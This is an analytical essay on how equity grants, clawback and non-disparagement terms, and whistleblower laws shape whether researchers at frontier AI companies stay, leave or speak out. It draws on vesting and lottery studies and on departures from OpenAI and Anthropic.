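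Equity plans often state that Delaware law governs them. Under section 925 of California's Labor Code, someone who mainly lives and works in California can cancel a clause that takes away the protection of California law or sends her dispute to another state, if her employer required it as a condition of employment. She does not have this right if her own lawyer negotiated the clause, so a recruit who sensibly hires a lawyer to handle a $100 million offer may lose protection that she would have kept without one. The company could also argue that section 925 does not apply because it never required her to accept the equity.

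Each side has an incentive to sue first, in the state whose law favors it. Courts can also decide two parts of the same dispute differently. Rutledge defeated his non-compete agreement under one state's law but not the RSU clause under another's. Cantor Fitzgerald lost in Hong Kong when it tried to stop Ainslie and a colleague from working for a rival, but it won in Delaware on the deferred payments.

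No published decision settles whether a frontier AI company can enforce forfeiture and clawback terms. A researcher who works in San Francisco, signed without a lawyer and sues in California would probably keep her vested shares after joining a competitor. One who works remotely from a state that follows Delaware's approach might well lose them.

### Limits on buying silence

Even a valid contract cannot stop an employee from reporting some kinds of wrongdoing. Under Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), nobody may impede a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can punish a company for an agreement's wording without finding that it kept anyone quiet. In 2023 it fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over such agreements. It also fined Monolith Resources,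 a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees give up their right to a whistleblower's reward.

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements made staff give up whistleblower rewards, get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and promise not to criticise it, with no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its policies protected staff who made lawful disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC is not known to have acted on the complaint, but it often closes inquiries without announcing them, so this doesn't show that it found the agreements lawful.

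The rule covers only securities law, but a company can break securities law by misleading investors about safety. A listed company makes many more formal statements to investors than a private one, so an Anthropic researcher who thinks the company has misdescribed its safety testing may have more to report now than before the November listing.

In California, a company may not use a separation agreement to stop a former employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. If the agreement includes a non-disparagement clause, it must also say that she can still disclose such acts. The company must tell her that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadlines would normally have just met that minimum.

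This law covers disclosures to the public as well as to officials, but only about conduct the employee has reason to believe is unlawful. A report that an employer falsified test results for a regulator might qualify, but a report that it is racing to build something it can't control would not, unless doing so broke a law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A former employee who says that a company ignored its framework may therefore now be describing an unlawful act, not just a broken promise as before. No court has yet decided this.

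SB 53 has its own whistleblower rules, which are narrower. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so someone who trains coding models may not qualify. Employers can't use a contract to stop covered employees from telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Part of the definition of a catastrophic risk is that it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The rules don't protect employees who talk to journalists.

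Federal labour law protects ordinary employees who discuss their pay and working conditions or act together to improve them. In 2023, the National Labor Relations Board ruled against McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital that had offered severance to eleven furloughed staff in return for broad promises of confidentiality and non-disparagement. The board held that merely offering such an agreement was unlawful. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 but did not endorse all of the board's reasoning. The board also often changes its positions when a new president appoints members.

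The decision excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, assign or discipline others. A research lead who runs a team of six probably counts as one. The protection is therefore least likely to cover the people who know most about a company's decisions. Employees who are covered must still connect their criticism to working conditions, which is easier for complaints about unpaid overtime than for warnings about the risk of human extinction.

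The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced in May 2025, would fill some of these gaps. It would protect current and former staff who report AI security flaws, breaches of federal law or serious dangers to the public, either to the government or inside the company. Employers could not use contracts to waive these protections. At last report the bill was still in committee, so staff cannot rely on it yet.

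None of these laws clearly protects a researcher who wants to tell the public that her former employer is acting lawfully but recklessly. She has to rely on the contract being invalid or on the company choosing not to enforce it.

### Bonuses that employees must repay

California restricted another kind of clawback with AB 692, which applies to contracts signed since the start of 2026. The law generally bars employers from making a worker repay a debt, or pay a penalty or fee, because her employment ends. Legislators mainly wanted to protect low-paid workers who owed their employers for training, but the law also covers AI researchers.

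It makes an exception for some bonuses paid at the start of a job. To use it, the employer has to meet several conditions:

- The repayment terms are in a separate agreement, and the worker has at least five business days to consult a lawyer about it.
- The repayment period is no longer than two years, and the amount she owes falls in proportion to the time she stays, with no interest.
- She can choose to receive the bonus at the end of the period instead, with nothing to repay.
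- She owes money only if she chooses to leave or the employer dismisses her for misconduct.

The exception is for signing bonuses, so a company has a weaker legal claim to recover a retention bonus that it paid in advance to an existing employee. Companies can easily avoid this problem by paying in instalments, as OpenAI did with its 2025 bonuses. A company can lawfully withhold the remaining instalments when someone leaves, for the same reason that Citigroup could keep Schachter's shares.

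A company that cancels a departing employee's vested equity might also be charging the employee a penalty under AB 692. A researcher's lawyer would certainly argue this, though the law was probably not written with such cancellations in mind, and the company would argue that it was applying a condition of the grant.

### Three researchers

Suppose all three researchers live and work in California.

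An employee has 50,000 unvested RSUs, worth $4 million, and resigns to join a university. She loses all of them, even if the next 25,000 were due to vest a week later or she left because she objected to the company's conduct. Her lawyer would check for an acceleration clause or a written promise of special treatment and, if there was neither, would probably advise her not to sue.

Another employee has $3 million of vested shares, which the company cancels after she tells a newspaper that it is neglecting safety. She has a strong case if the ban on criticism appeared only in her exit papers and all she got for signing them was permission to keep her own shares. The shares are probably wages, and she received nothing new for her promise. If she worked at OpenAI, she could also cite its 2024 promise not to cancel vested units, though this would help only if a court read that promise as covering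 shares.

Her position is worse if the original award agreement clearly made the shares conditional on never criticising the company. She could still argue that California bars employers from taking back earned wages under any condition. The company would answer that she had not fully earned the shares, and would want a Delaware court to decide. If she had received $100,000 in severance for her silence, she might keep the shares but have to repay the severance.

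The third employee received a $1 million signing bonus in 2026, which she must repay in full if she leaves within two years. She resigns after ten months. She probably owes nothing, because the repayment doesn't fall over time and so the company can't use the exception in AB 692. If the agreement had met all the exception's conditions, she would owe 14/24 of the bonus, or about $583,000, which is more than the $500,000 she would have kept after tax at 50%. If the company had dismissed her without misconduct, she would owe nothing under either version of the agreement.

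### Why an unenforceable term can still deter

A researcher who is fairly sure she would win in court may still keep quiet because a lawsuit can take years. Schachter filed his case in 1998 and finally lost in 2009. Shah sued in 2019 and won, but the appeal judges did not settle his award until April 2024, more than six years after Skillz dismissed him.

Suppose a company cancels $4 million of vested equity, and the former employee has a 90% chance of winning back its value. The case takes five years and costs her $300,000 in legal fees. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, and with no interest on the award, her claim is worth about $1.94 million today, less than half the value of the canceled equity. If a lawyer took the case for a third of the winnings instead, she would avoid the fees, but her claim would be worth about $1.49 million. She would also have to live without the money for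 five years, so she might sensibly accept if the company offered her $1.5 million to settle, even though its case is weak.

An employee has to weigh all this before she speaks, often within days. If she finds a lawyer in time, the lawyer will probably tell her the law is unsettled. Some legal deadlines are short too. A complaint to the National Labor Relations Board is due within six months, and an employee of a listed company who has suffered retaliation for reporting fraud has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

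Research on non-compete agreements suggests that many people obey terms that no court would enforce. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara used a survey of about 11,500 American workers to compare states that enforce these agreements with states that don't. In both, workers who had signed a non-compete were less likely to move to a competitor, and many gave the agreement as a reason for turning down an offer. Those who thought their employer would sue were more likely to have turned down an offer. The survey can't rule out other differences between people who sign such agreements and people who don't. AI researchers can also afford better legal advice than most workers, though they have much more to lose.

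Who has to sue depends largely on whether the employee has sold her shares. A private company that keeps its own share register can cancel a former employee's entry or leave her out of a tender offer, and she then has to sue. If she has already sold and been paid, the company has to sue her, as LKQ had to sue Rutledge. It must then pay lawyers for years and explain in public why it wants to punish a former employee for speaking. Anthropic and SpaceX staff can reach that safer position by selling as their lock-ups end, whatever their contracts say, while OpenAI staff have to wait for the next sale.

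A company has little reason to remove a void clause if the only risk is that a judge will one day refuse to enforce it. Cantor Fitzgerald's own documents suggested that it used its clause to avoid paying about 40% of its former partners, and only six of them brought the case that tested it. The SEC's rule and the McLaren Macomb decision address this by making it unlawful to use such a clause at all. AB 692 does too, but a worker who wins under it is guaranteed only the greater of $5,000 or her actual losses, plus her lawyers' fees. A company using a $1 million bonus to keep someone might accept that cost.

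## Predicting from studies whether wealth makes people leave

Most AI researchers have both unvested equity to stay for and savings that would help them leave, so it is hard to tell from their behaviour how strong each effect is. Economists look for events that change only one of the two. When a company lets options vest early, for example, an executive who stays is no richer than she would have been, but she can now leave without forfeiting the options. A lottery prize makes the winner richer whether or not she keeps her job.

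### Executives whose options vested early

Comparing companies that grant a lot of equity with those that grant little doesn't help much in predicting whether equity will make people stay or leave. Boards may defer more pay when their executives have the best offers elsewhere, so a company with a lot of unvested equity can lose as many people as one with none.

A US accounting rule adopted in December 2004 allowed a better test. It made companies record the cost of stock options, including old ones that had not yet vested. Companies could avoid the charge on old options by letting them vest before the rule took effect, and Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) report in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* that 723 did so. The options vested 19 months early on average, which let a chief executive leave with an extra $0.8 million in options, about as much as a year's equity pay.

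Each company's deadline depended on when its financial year ended, which the company had decided long before. Some had to act in 2005 and others in 2006. Departures rose first at the companies with the earlier deadline and a year later at the others, so a general hiring boom is unlikely to explain both increases.

Jochem and colleagues estimate that when a company accelerated the vesting of one standard deviation more of its options (roughly the typical difference between companies), the share of chief executives who left voluntarily in the following year rose from 5% to 21.2%. Turnover among a wider group of top executives rose from 8.8% to 21.3%.

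This is a large response to $0.8 million, larger than the logarithmic scale used earlier would suggest for people who were probably already rich. Many of them may have already decided to leave and were only waiting for a vesting date. In a 2015 draft, Jochem and colleagues found that departures fell again after a year at the companies that had acted first, which fits that explanation. They also found no increase in departures among outside directors, who held little unvested equity.

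The estimate describes companies that accelerated vesting because of the deadline, and the authors warn that it may not apply to companies that would never have done so. Executives also differ from researchers, though a well-known AI researcher may get as many job offers as a chief executive. Companies that lost people responded by raising the pay of their remaining executives by 11%, compared with companies that had accelerated vesting but lost nobody. An AI company in that position could make larger refresher grants, so a wave of departures might be short.

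### Ordinary staff before and after vesting

Among ordinary staff, options seem to delay departures more than they prevent them. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) compares staff turnover at individual US workplaces before and after companies made large option grants below executive level. During the roughly three years of vesting, annual departures fell by about 2% of the workforce. In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested in full, departures rose and cancelled 87% of the earlier reduction.

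Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees leave in a normal year. On these figures, about 180 would leave in each of the first three years after the grant and about 252 in the fourth. Over the four years, the company would lose 792 people instead of 800.

The effect appeared only when the stock market had done well since the grant, which made the options worth waiting for. This suggests the options themselves kept people in their jobs, since a strong market usually brings more outside offers and would otherwise have increased departures. A 2014 draft of *The Option To Quit* found a larger effect at companies that led their markets, as frontier AI companies do. But the data cover whole workplaces and don't show how much any individual forfeited by leaving.

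*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) uses records of individual employees. The data come from US-listed Chinese companies between 1999 and 2014, according to *Employee Stock Options* (Chen, 2025), a review of this research. Shortly after a vesting date, option holders quit at a rate 88% to 239% higher than usual. If 1% of them quit in an ordinary month, between 1.9% and 3.4% would quit in the month after vesting. Gong and colleagues estimate that people had delayed leaving by three to five months. The pattern appeared only in voluntary departures and was stronger among people with more valuable options.

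Most staff at AI companies vest every month or quarter, so they have fewer large vesting dates to wait for. Their departures should be spread more evenly than those in the Chinese data, except around the cliffs that some companies still use. If a company makes refresher grants before the old ones run out, the fourth-year rise in departures seen in the American workplaces may not come until the company stops making grants or its share price collapses.

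A fall in the share price may make options less effective at retaining staff than their remaining value would suggest. Dunford, Oler and Boudreau studied top US executives between 1996 and 2006 and found that those whose options had exercise prices above the share price were more likely to resign, even after accounting for the chance that the options would recover. At AI companies, recent recruits with high exercise prices are most exposed to this. Early Anthropic employees with options at a few dollars a share are less exposed, as are holders of RSUs, which have no exercise price.

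### Why companies give options to ordinary staff

A junior engineer at a large company can hardly affect its share price, so options give her little reason to work harder. They are also risky, and most people would accept a smaller amount in cash instead. Paul Oyer and Scott Schaefer studied why employers grant them anyway, using data on US-listed companies in 1999. In Chen's summary, their evidence suggests that companies use options to retain staff, and it is mixed on whether they also use them to attract particular kinds of recruit. It counts against the explanations that companies grant options to motivate ordinary staff or to save cash.

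Oyer had earlier argued that options adjust pay automatically. When an industry booms, rivals offer higher salaries, but the value of employees' options rises too, so the company doesn't have to renegotiate everyone's pay. In a slump, both fall. This works for an AI company as long as its shares rise and fall with the industry. If its shares drop after a failed model while rivals are still hiring, those rivals can poach its staff cheaply.

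Companies also seem to adjust grants to the risk of losing people. *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) found that when a US state adopted a legal doctrine that made it harder to move to a rival, companies there cut option grants to executives and ordinary staff, and that they raised grants again when states later rejected the doctrine. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so AI companies there have more reason than most employers to rely on equity.

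### Listings and sales of companies

When a company lists its shares or is sold, staff may be able to turn equity into cash, but their workplace often changes too. If more staff then leave, the cause could be either the cash or the changes at work.

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compares US technology companies that completed a stock market listing with companies that applied to list and then withdrew. Companies that withdraw may be weaker to begin with, so he used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each application, which affect whether a company goes ahead but should have little to do with the quality of its research. After listing, companies lost more of their skilled inventors, and the inventors who stayed became less productive. The companies also attracted new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

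Cash could explain these results, since newly rich inventors might both leave more often and work less hard. But Bernstein found that innovation declined less where the chief executive chaired the board and so had less to fear from shareholders, which cash would not easily explain. Pressure from new shareholders probably explains at least part of the decline, and perhaps some of the departures. Bernstein tracked inventors through their patents, which don't show how much stock anyone had sold.

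The evidence on company sales points more clearly to the workplace as the reason people leave. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) used US census data on about 3,700 high-tech start-ups that larger companies bought between 1990 and 2011. Kim matched employees who came with a start-up to people of similar age, sex and pay whom the same buyer hired in the normal way that year. In the first year after the purchase, 34% of the acquired employees left, compared with 12% of the ordinary recruits. The gap narrowed over the next two years.

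Kim argues that the acquired employees left because they had not chosen their new employer. To test this, he measured how entrepreneurial each company was by how often its former staff joined start-ups. Acquired employees were more likely to leave if their start-up had scored higher than the buyer. Ordinary recruits who had moved between similarly mismatched companies were no more likely to leave, presumably because they had known what they were joining.

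Money from the sale doesn't explain this result well, because a payout of the same size would free people to leave whether or not the buyer was bureaucratic. Buyers also commonly give acquired staff new equity that vests over three or four years, so many probably left despite a financial reason to stay. And a sale doesn't always make staff rich. In a study of 1,245 purchases of US-listed companies that Chen cites, 80% of the deals cancelled employees' options or greatly reduced their value.

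Kim could not observe equity holdings, however, or reliably separate resignations from dismissals. He left out anyone who did not work for the buyer for at least two quarters, as well as founders and the earliest employees, who usually have the most equity. His results were similar when he put founders and early employees back in. But most people in his sample had joined later and may have received little from the sale, so the study is better evidence of how a changed workplace affects departures than of how wealth does.

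Staff may also leave when a particular person does. Kim and Kim, in *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, studied start-ups whose founders died young, since a death is unlikely to be a response to trouble at the company. More employees left after the deaths, especially at older and larger start-ups. An AI company that loses a founder soon after listing could therefore see many resignations that have little to do with the listing.

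Anthropic's November listing, which lets former employees sell too, may eventually help to separate these causes. If departures jump each time the lock-up releases more shares, staff were probably waiting for cash. If they jump after large vesting dates, staff were probably waiting to avoid forfeiting shares. Departures after a change of strategy would suggest that people left because of the workplace.

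### Lottery winners

Lotteries give the clearest evidence on the effect of wealth, because chance decides who wins and the prize doesn't depend on staying with an employer. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues studied about 200,000 Swedish lottery players aged 21 to 64, comparing people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts.

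Winners' annual earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize, and the effect lasted more than ten years. A prize of one million kronor, about $140,000, reduced the average winner's earnings by about $1,500 a year, their chance of being in work by two percentage points, and their working week by 1.3 hours. Winners were no more likely than other players to change employer, occupation or industry. Shorter hours explain about four-fifths of the drop in pay, so few people seem to have used the money to move to a lower-paid job they liked better.

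If an AI researcher gained $10 million after tax and the Swedish estimate held, she would earn $110,000 a year less. The estimate for being in work is two percentage points per $140,000. Since $10 million is about 71.4 times that amount, the same scaling would give a change of about 143 percentage points, which is impossible.

Years of pay are a better measure of the gain. The Swedish prize was worth about five years' earnings for the average player, while $10 million is ten years' pay for a researcher who earns $1 million a year.

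| How the Swedish result is scaled | Fall in yearly earnings | Fall in the chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| By the size of the gain in dollars | $110,000 | 143 points (impossible) |
| By years of pay, for a researcher on $1 million | $110,000 (11%) | 4 points |
| By years of pay, for a researcher on $500,000 | $110,000 (22%) | 8 points |

Even the last two rows are weak evidence. Fewer than 9% of the players won more than $1,400, and the largest lump sum in the scratch-card lottery was about $700,000. A Swede who won that much could work less but might still need a salary. Someone with $10 million could stop working for good, and we can't tell from the smaller prizes how many people would. An older survey of Massachusetts winners included bigger prizes, but Cesarini and colleagues note that its results were sensitive to a few people who had won more than $2 million.

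Unlike lottery winners, researchers also expect their wealth before they get it. Someone who expects to be rich in three years may start turning down projects or planning her departure well before she can sell any shares. She will also usually vest more equity if she stays, while a lottery winner gets nothing extra from her employer for staying.

Americans reacted more strongly than Swedes. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used tax records for 90,731 people who had won at least $30,000. For every $100 of extra wealth, yearly earnings fell by $2.30 on average and by $3.10 in the quarter of households with the highest incomes. At the higher rate, our researcher would earn $310,000 a year less, a drop nearly three times the Swedish figure. But the median gain was only about $44,000 after tax, so extrapolating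 to $10 million is no safer here than with the Swedish result.

The American winners were somewhat more likely to become self-employed in businesses that earned them $15,000 a year or less, but the prizes had no measurable effect on starting more profitable ones. A researcher who leaves to found an AI company can usually raise money from investors, so personal wealth may matter less to her than to someone opening a shop.

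Neither study measured whether wealth makes people refuse tasks or criticise their employers. A researcher could rely on her savings to do both while keeping the same job and pay, and none of these statistics would change.

### Retention rates at AI companies

The best-known figures for AI companies come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. In May 2025 it published the share of recruits who were still at each company two years after joining. The last column converts this to a yearly rate, assuming people left at a steady pace.

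| Company | Still there after two years | Implied departures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

SignalFire can detect a departure only when someone's profile changes, and some people update theirs late or never. A profile also seldom shows whether the person resigned or lost their job. The Meta figure covers a far larger and more varied group than Meta's AI researchers.

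If people left mainly because they could cash out, retention should be lowest where staff can sell shares most easily. Google DeepMind and Meta both pay in listed shares, yet DeepMind is near the top of the retention table and Meta is at the bottom. OpenAI had held several share sales before May 2025, while Anthropic held its first buyback only that month, so the difference in their retention fits the cash explanation better. But Anthropic's staff could also have stayed because they liked their employer more or expected its shares to rise faster. Four companies are too few to decide between these explanations.

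The figures are also out of date, because they predate Meta's largest offers to AI researchers, OpenAI's $6.6 billion share sale and the listings of SpaceX and Anthropic. A newer count would have to follow people who joined at the same time, because a company that doubles its staff in a year has many employees who have barely had time to leave.

### What the studies predict for AI researchers

Together, the studies suggest that most newly rich researchers will stay while they have a lot of unvested equity. Departures should rise when large grants finish vesting and the company doesn't replace them, and many of the people who leave then will have wanted to go for months. Wealth on its own should have a smaller effect. If the 2,800 Anthropic employees with estimated holdings above $10 million behaved like the Swedish winners, with wealth measured in years of pay, about 110 to 220 of them would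 stop working, or 2% to 4% of the company's staff. This estimate is very rough because the holdings are before tax and include unvested equity. It also leaves out people who would move to another job, though the lottery studies suggest few would.

This prediction could be wrong in either direction because the sums at AI companies are so much larger. In the study of early vesting, $0.8 million was enough to change when many chief executives left. Anthropic's staff had an average of $16 million in RSUs still to vest at the listing, which could give them a much stronger reason to stay. But a researcher who has already sold $30 million of shares may not care about another $16 million, and the studies include too few people that rich to show how they behave. Unlike lottery winners, who get rich alone, a whole team at an AI company can become rich in the same week and leave together to start a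 rival. Jochem and colleagues found something similar in their 2015 draft, where early vesting made groups of top executives more likely to leave high-performing companies.

The lottery studies cover people in all kinds of jobs, but many AI researchers think their work could do great good or great harm. Someone who thinks her company is making AI safer may stay long after she stops needing the salary. If she decides it is being reckless, she may give up millions in unvested equity that would have kept an ordinary employee from leaving. Her wealth would make either choice easier, and the studies can't be used to predict which she would make.

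The field also changes a lot in the four years a grant takes to vest. A researcher who takes a year off may return to find her skills out of date, which is a reason to keep working however rich she is. If she expects AI to do most of her job within two years, she may stay to earn what she can while companies still pay so much for her work. But if she thinks the most important decisions about AI will be made in those two years, and that she could influence them better from outside, waiting for her equity to vest could mean missing the chance.

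## Checking the prediction against departures from AI companies

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board reinstated him and then stepped down. They said they might follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered him a job and promised places for all of them. On Tuesday night, the board agreed to take him back.

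### Money and loyalty in the OpenAI revolt

The staff had a lot of money at stake that weekend. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' equity at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times that of a sale that spring. The sale would probably have collapsed if most employees had left.

Suppose an employee had $3 million of vested units at the new price and $500,000 in other savings. If the units became worthless, her loss would score 1.9 on the logarithmic scale, three times the score for the researcher in the worked example. Signing the letter would have cost her very little by comparison, because Microsoft's chief technology officer had publicly promised to match OpenAI salaries, and she would not have to move if the board gave way.

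Loyalty was also a reason to sign the letter. Many employees admired Altman, liked their colleagues and thought the board was wrecking a company that did valuable work. An employee who cared only about Altman or only about the share sale would have signed. To learn which motive was stronger, we would need to know what employees did when the two conflicted, for example when they thought the board was right but had millions of dollars in shares to sell. More than 90% signed, so some people in that position probably did too, but nobody knows how many.

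The newest employees provide a little more evidence. OpenAI had fewer than 400 staff at the start of 2023, so at least 300 of the people who signed had joined during the year. If the sale had a two-year rule, as OpenAI's next sale did, none of them could have sold anything in it. In that case, they weren't signing to protect an immediate payout, though they still had unvested units to lose if the company collapsed.

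The letter did not mention the sale. It accused the directors of lacking competence, judgement and care for the mission, and of telling executives that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". Anthropic's interviewers now ask candidates how they would feel about a similar decision. When OpenAI's staff faced one, nearly all of them tried to save the company. They may have wanted the money, or they may have believed that OpenAI would do more good if it survived.

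Later accounts describe mixed motives. Helen Toner, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that staff had heard only two possible outcomes, Altman's return or the end of the company. She said some wanted to save the company because they were about to make a lot of money from the sale, while others loved their team or cared about the work. Some were also afraid to oppose Altman, she said. Toner lost her seat in the dispute and had reason to play down staff support for Altman, but she did not claim that money explained everything.

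Business Insider reported in December 2023 that few OpenAI employees had wanted to work for Microsoft, and that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign the letter. Probably fewer people would have resigned than signed. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter and wrote that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

### The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024

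Some employees drew the opposite conclusion from Altman's return. The board lost three members who had focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which "sealed the deal" for Daniel Kokotajlo, who was already thinking of leaving. He said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at the company and only about 16 remained by August 2024. He described people giving up one by one rather than walking out together.

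At the 18% yearly departure rate implied by OpenAI's later retention figures, about four of the 30 safety researchers would have left in those eight months, but 14 did. A round of share sales had ended in March, so the timing fits the idea that people wait for cash before leaving. But staff in other teams could sell in that round too, so the sale doesn't explain why the safety researchers left more than three times as fast as the company-wide rate suggests.

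Disagreement with the company is a better explanation. Jan Leike said publicly when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo described a chilling effect on people who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, though he said he couldn't speak for everyone who left. The count of 30 is one former colleague's estimate, and a team the company has just broken up may lose people for ordinary career reasons.

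### Jacob Coxon and the six-month cliff

Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic from May 2026, in both cases on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model. In early September he resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were racing to get there first (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

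Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its equity starts to vest after six. He told *Scoop* that none of his equity had vested and that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Mills, 2026). Anthropic was reportedly aiming to go public as early as mid-October, so he gave up equity he might soon have been able to sell.

The size of his grant is not public. If it was worth $8 million and vested evenly over four years with a six-month cliff, he forfeited all of it by leaving after four months. Without the cliff, he would have kept about $667,000 and forfeited $7.33 million. On these assumptions, the cliff added only 9% to his loss, and he would have had to stay for years to earn most of the equity he gave up.

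The cliff mattered more to the date he left. If he had waited two more months, he would have kept $1 million, or $500,000 for each extra month. After the cliff, each month would have been worth only $167,000. A person who had already decided to leave and cared mainly about money would have waited, as many option holders in the Chinese vesting study did.

Coxon's account suggests why he didn't stay until the cliff. He had become frightened of the models Anthropic was about to train, and thought that a later generation might come up with research ideas as good as a human's. He decided to leave after a conversation about the company's plans for the next year, in which some people no longer expected regulation to arrive in time. Staying would have meant working for two more months on what worried him.

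His case shows that a six-month cliff can fail to keep someone for even eight weeks. But it can't show how often cliffs succeed, because nobody notices when an employee waits for the vesting date before resigning.

Equity he had already earned at OpenAI may also have made it easier for him to leave another employer and give up equity there. After more than two and a half years at OpenAI, he would have vested over half of a typical first grant. OpenAI's August 2026 buyback was open to former employees, and any of his units more than two years old might have qualified. He told Mills that he still held OpenAI equity, but not how much it was worth or whether he had sold any.

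The forfeiture made Coxon's warning more credible, because he had no Anthropic shares whose price could rise. Newton (2026) argues in *The AI safety vibe shift* that AI companies are flawed messengers about the danger of their products, because people can reasonably suspect them of marketing or of trying to shape regulation in their favor. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) An employee with $1 million of newly vested shares would face the same suspicion, since a warning that AI could end humanity also advertises how powerful it is.

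He could still profit from his OpenAI equity if his warning drove customers or researchers from Anthropic to OpenAI, or made investors more excited about AI in general. But he also criticised OpenAI, and the slowdown he wants would probably reduce the value of both companies, so on balance his remaining equity gave him a reason to keep quiet. The forfeiture makes his sincerity more credible, but it is not evidence that his forecast is right. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried that it would under pressure.

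### People who left after vesting

A month after Coxon resigned, New York Magazine published interviews with him and seven other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They had left in different years and for different reasons, according to a Chinese newsletter's account of the interviews, *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026). Some feared losing control of AI, and others objected to military work. Pamela Mishkin, who had led OpenAI's economic research team, was concerned about how AI would affect people's jobs.

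The newsletter also describes an essay in The Atlantic by David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI after overseeing safety reports for twelve frontier model releases. He wrote that the company needed to run more like a nuclear power station or a busy airport, but that he and his colleagues had hurried from one launch to the next with little time to consider deeper changes.

The table estimates how much of a first grant each of four former employees had earned when they left, assuming it vested evenly over four years. It leaves out refresher grants.

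| Employee and company | Time there | Share of first grant vested |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff Wu, OpenAI | 6 years | 100% |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | About 6 years | 100% |
| David Robinson, OpenAI | 3.5 years | 88% |
| Jacob Coxon, OpenAI | About 2.7 years | 67% |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | 4 months | 0% (cliff) |

If people waited for their first grant to finish vesting before leaving, more of these departures should come just after four years, but none does. Robinson gave up the last eighth of his grant, while Wu and Brundage stayed about two years after theirs finished vesting. But refresher grants make the pattern harder to see, and four people who chose to speak publicly are far too few to test the prediction.

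Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". Their vested shares made it easier to leave, but don't show that they had been waiting for the money, because almost anyone who stays for years will have a good deal of vested stock. With monthly or quarterly vesting, almost everyone who leaves will also forfeit some unvested stock.

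The interviews also describe losses that the formula for the cost of leaving does not include. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher comparing resignation to giving up a nationality and asking who would protect him now. Coxon said staying at an AI company was one way to cope with feeling powerless, because an employee could at least watch the next model being trained. People who leave also lose access to computing power, inside information and colleagues. A researcher may stay to avoid these losses rather than to keep her unvested equity, and an outsider could not tell which from her decision alone.

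### Objecting without resigning

Two of Coxon's colleagues backed him publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means making an AI far smarter than people act as people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior staff were the most concerned.

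Employees who object publicly without resigning can expect to lose less money than those who resign. Suppose the researcher in the worked example, who would lose $3.47 million by leaving, thinks posting her objection publicly carries a 5% chance of dismissal. Her expected loss from posting is about $174,000. The chance of dismissal may be lower if she is hard to replace.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that top researchers have a lot of power over their employers because they are scarce. Their pay packages often have favorable vesting schedules, and their companies let them post freely about AI policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to supporting some of it,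 including a California bill on independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology.

If the employees are right, equity can make protest more effective as well as more expensive. A company that grants a researcher $100 million shows how much it wants to keep her, which she can use in an argument with its executives. A recent recruit who is easy to replace has much less power, though her unvested equity may be most of her wealth.

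Protest from inside still has limits. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed the three employees mentioned earlier, who say the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety. Whatever the real reason, other staff may now put the risk of dismissal above 5%.

Some objections are also safer for employees to make than others. Anthropic's own prospectus warned investors about catastrophic risks from AI, so an employee who says that AI might kill everyone is partly repeating her employer. Hubinger's comment that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence was more pointed. An employee who accused named executives of lying would risk more. The public posts don't show how many people have held back from such accusations.

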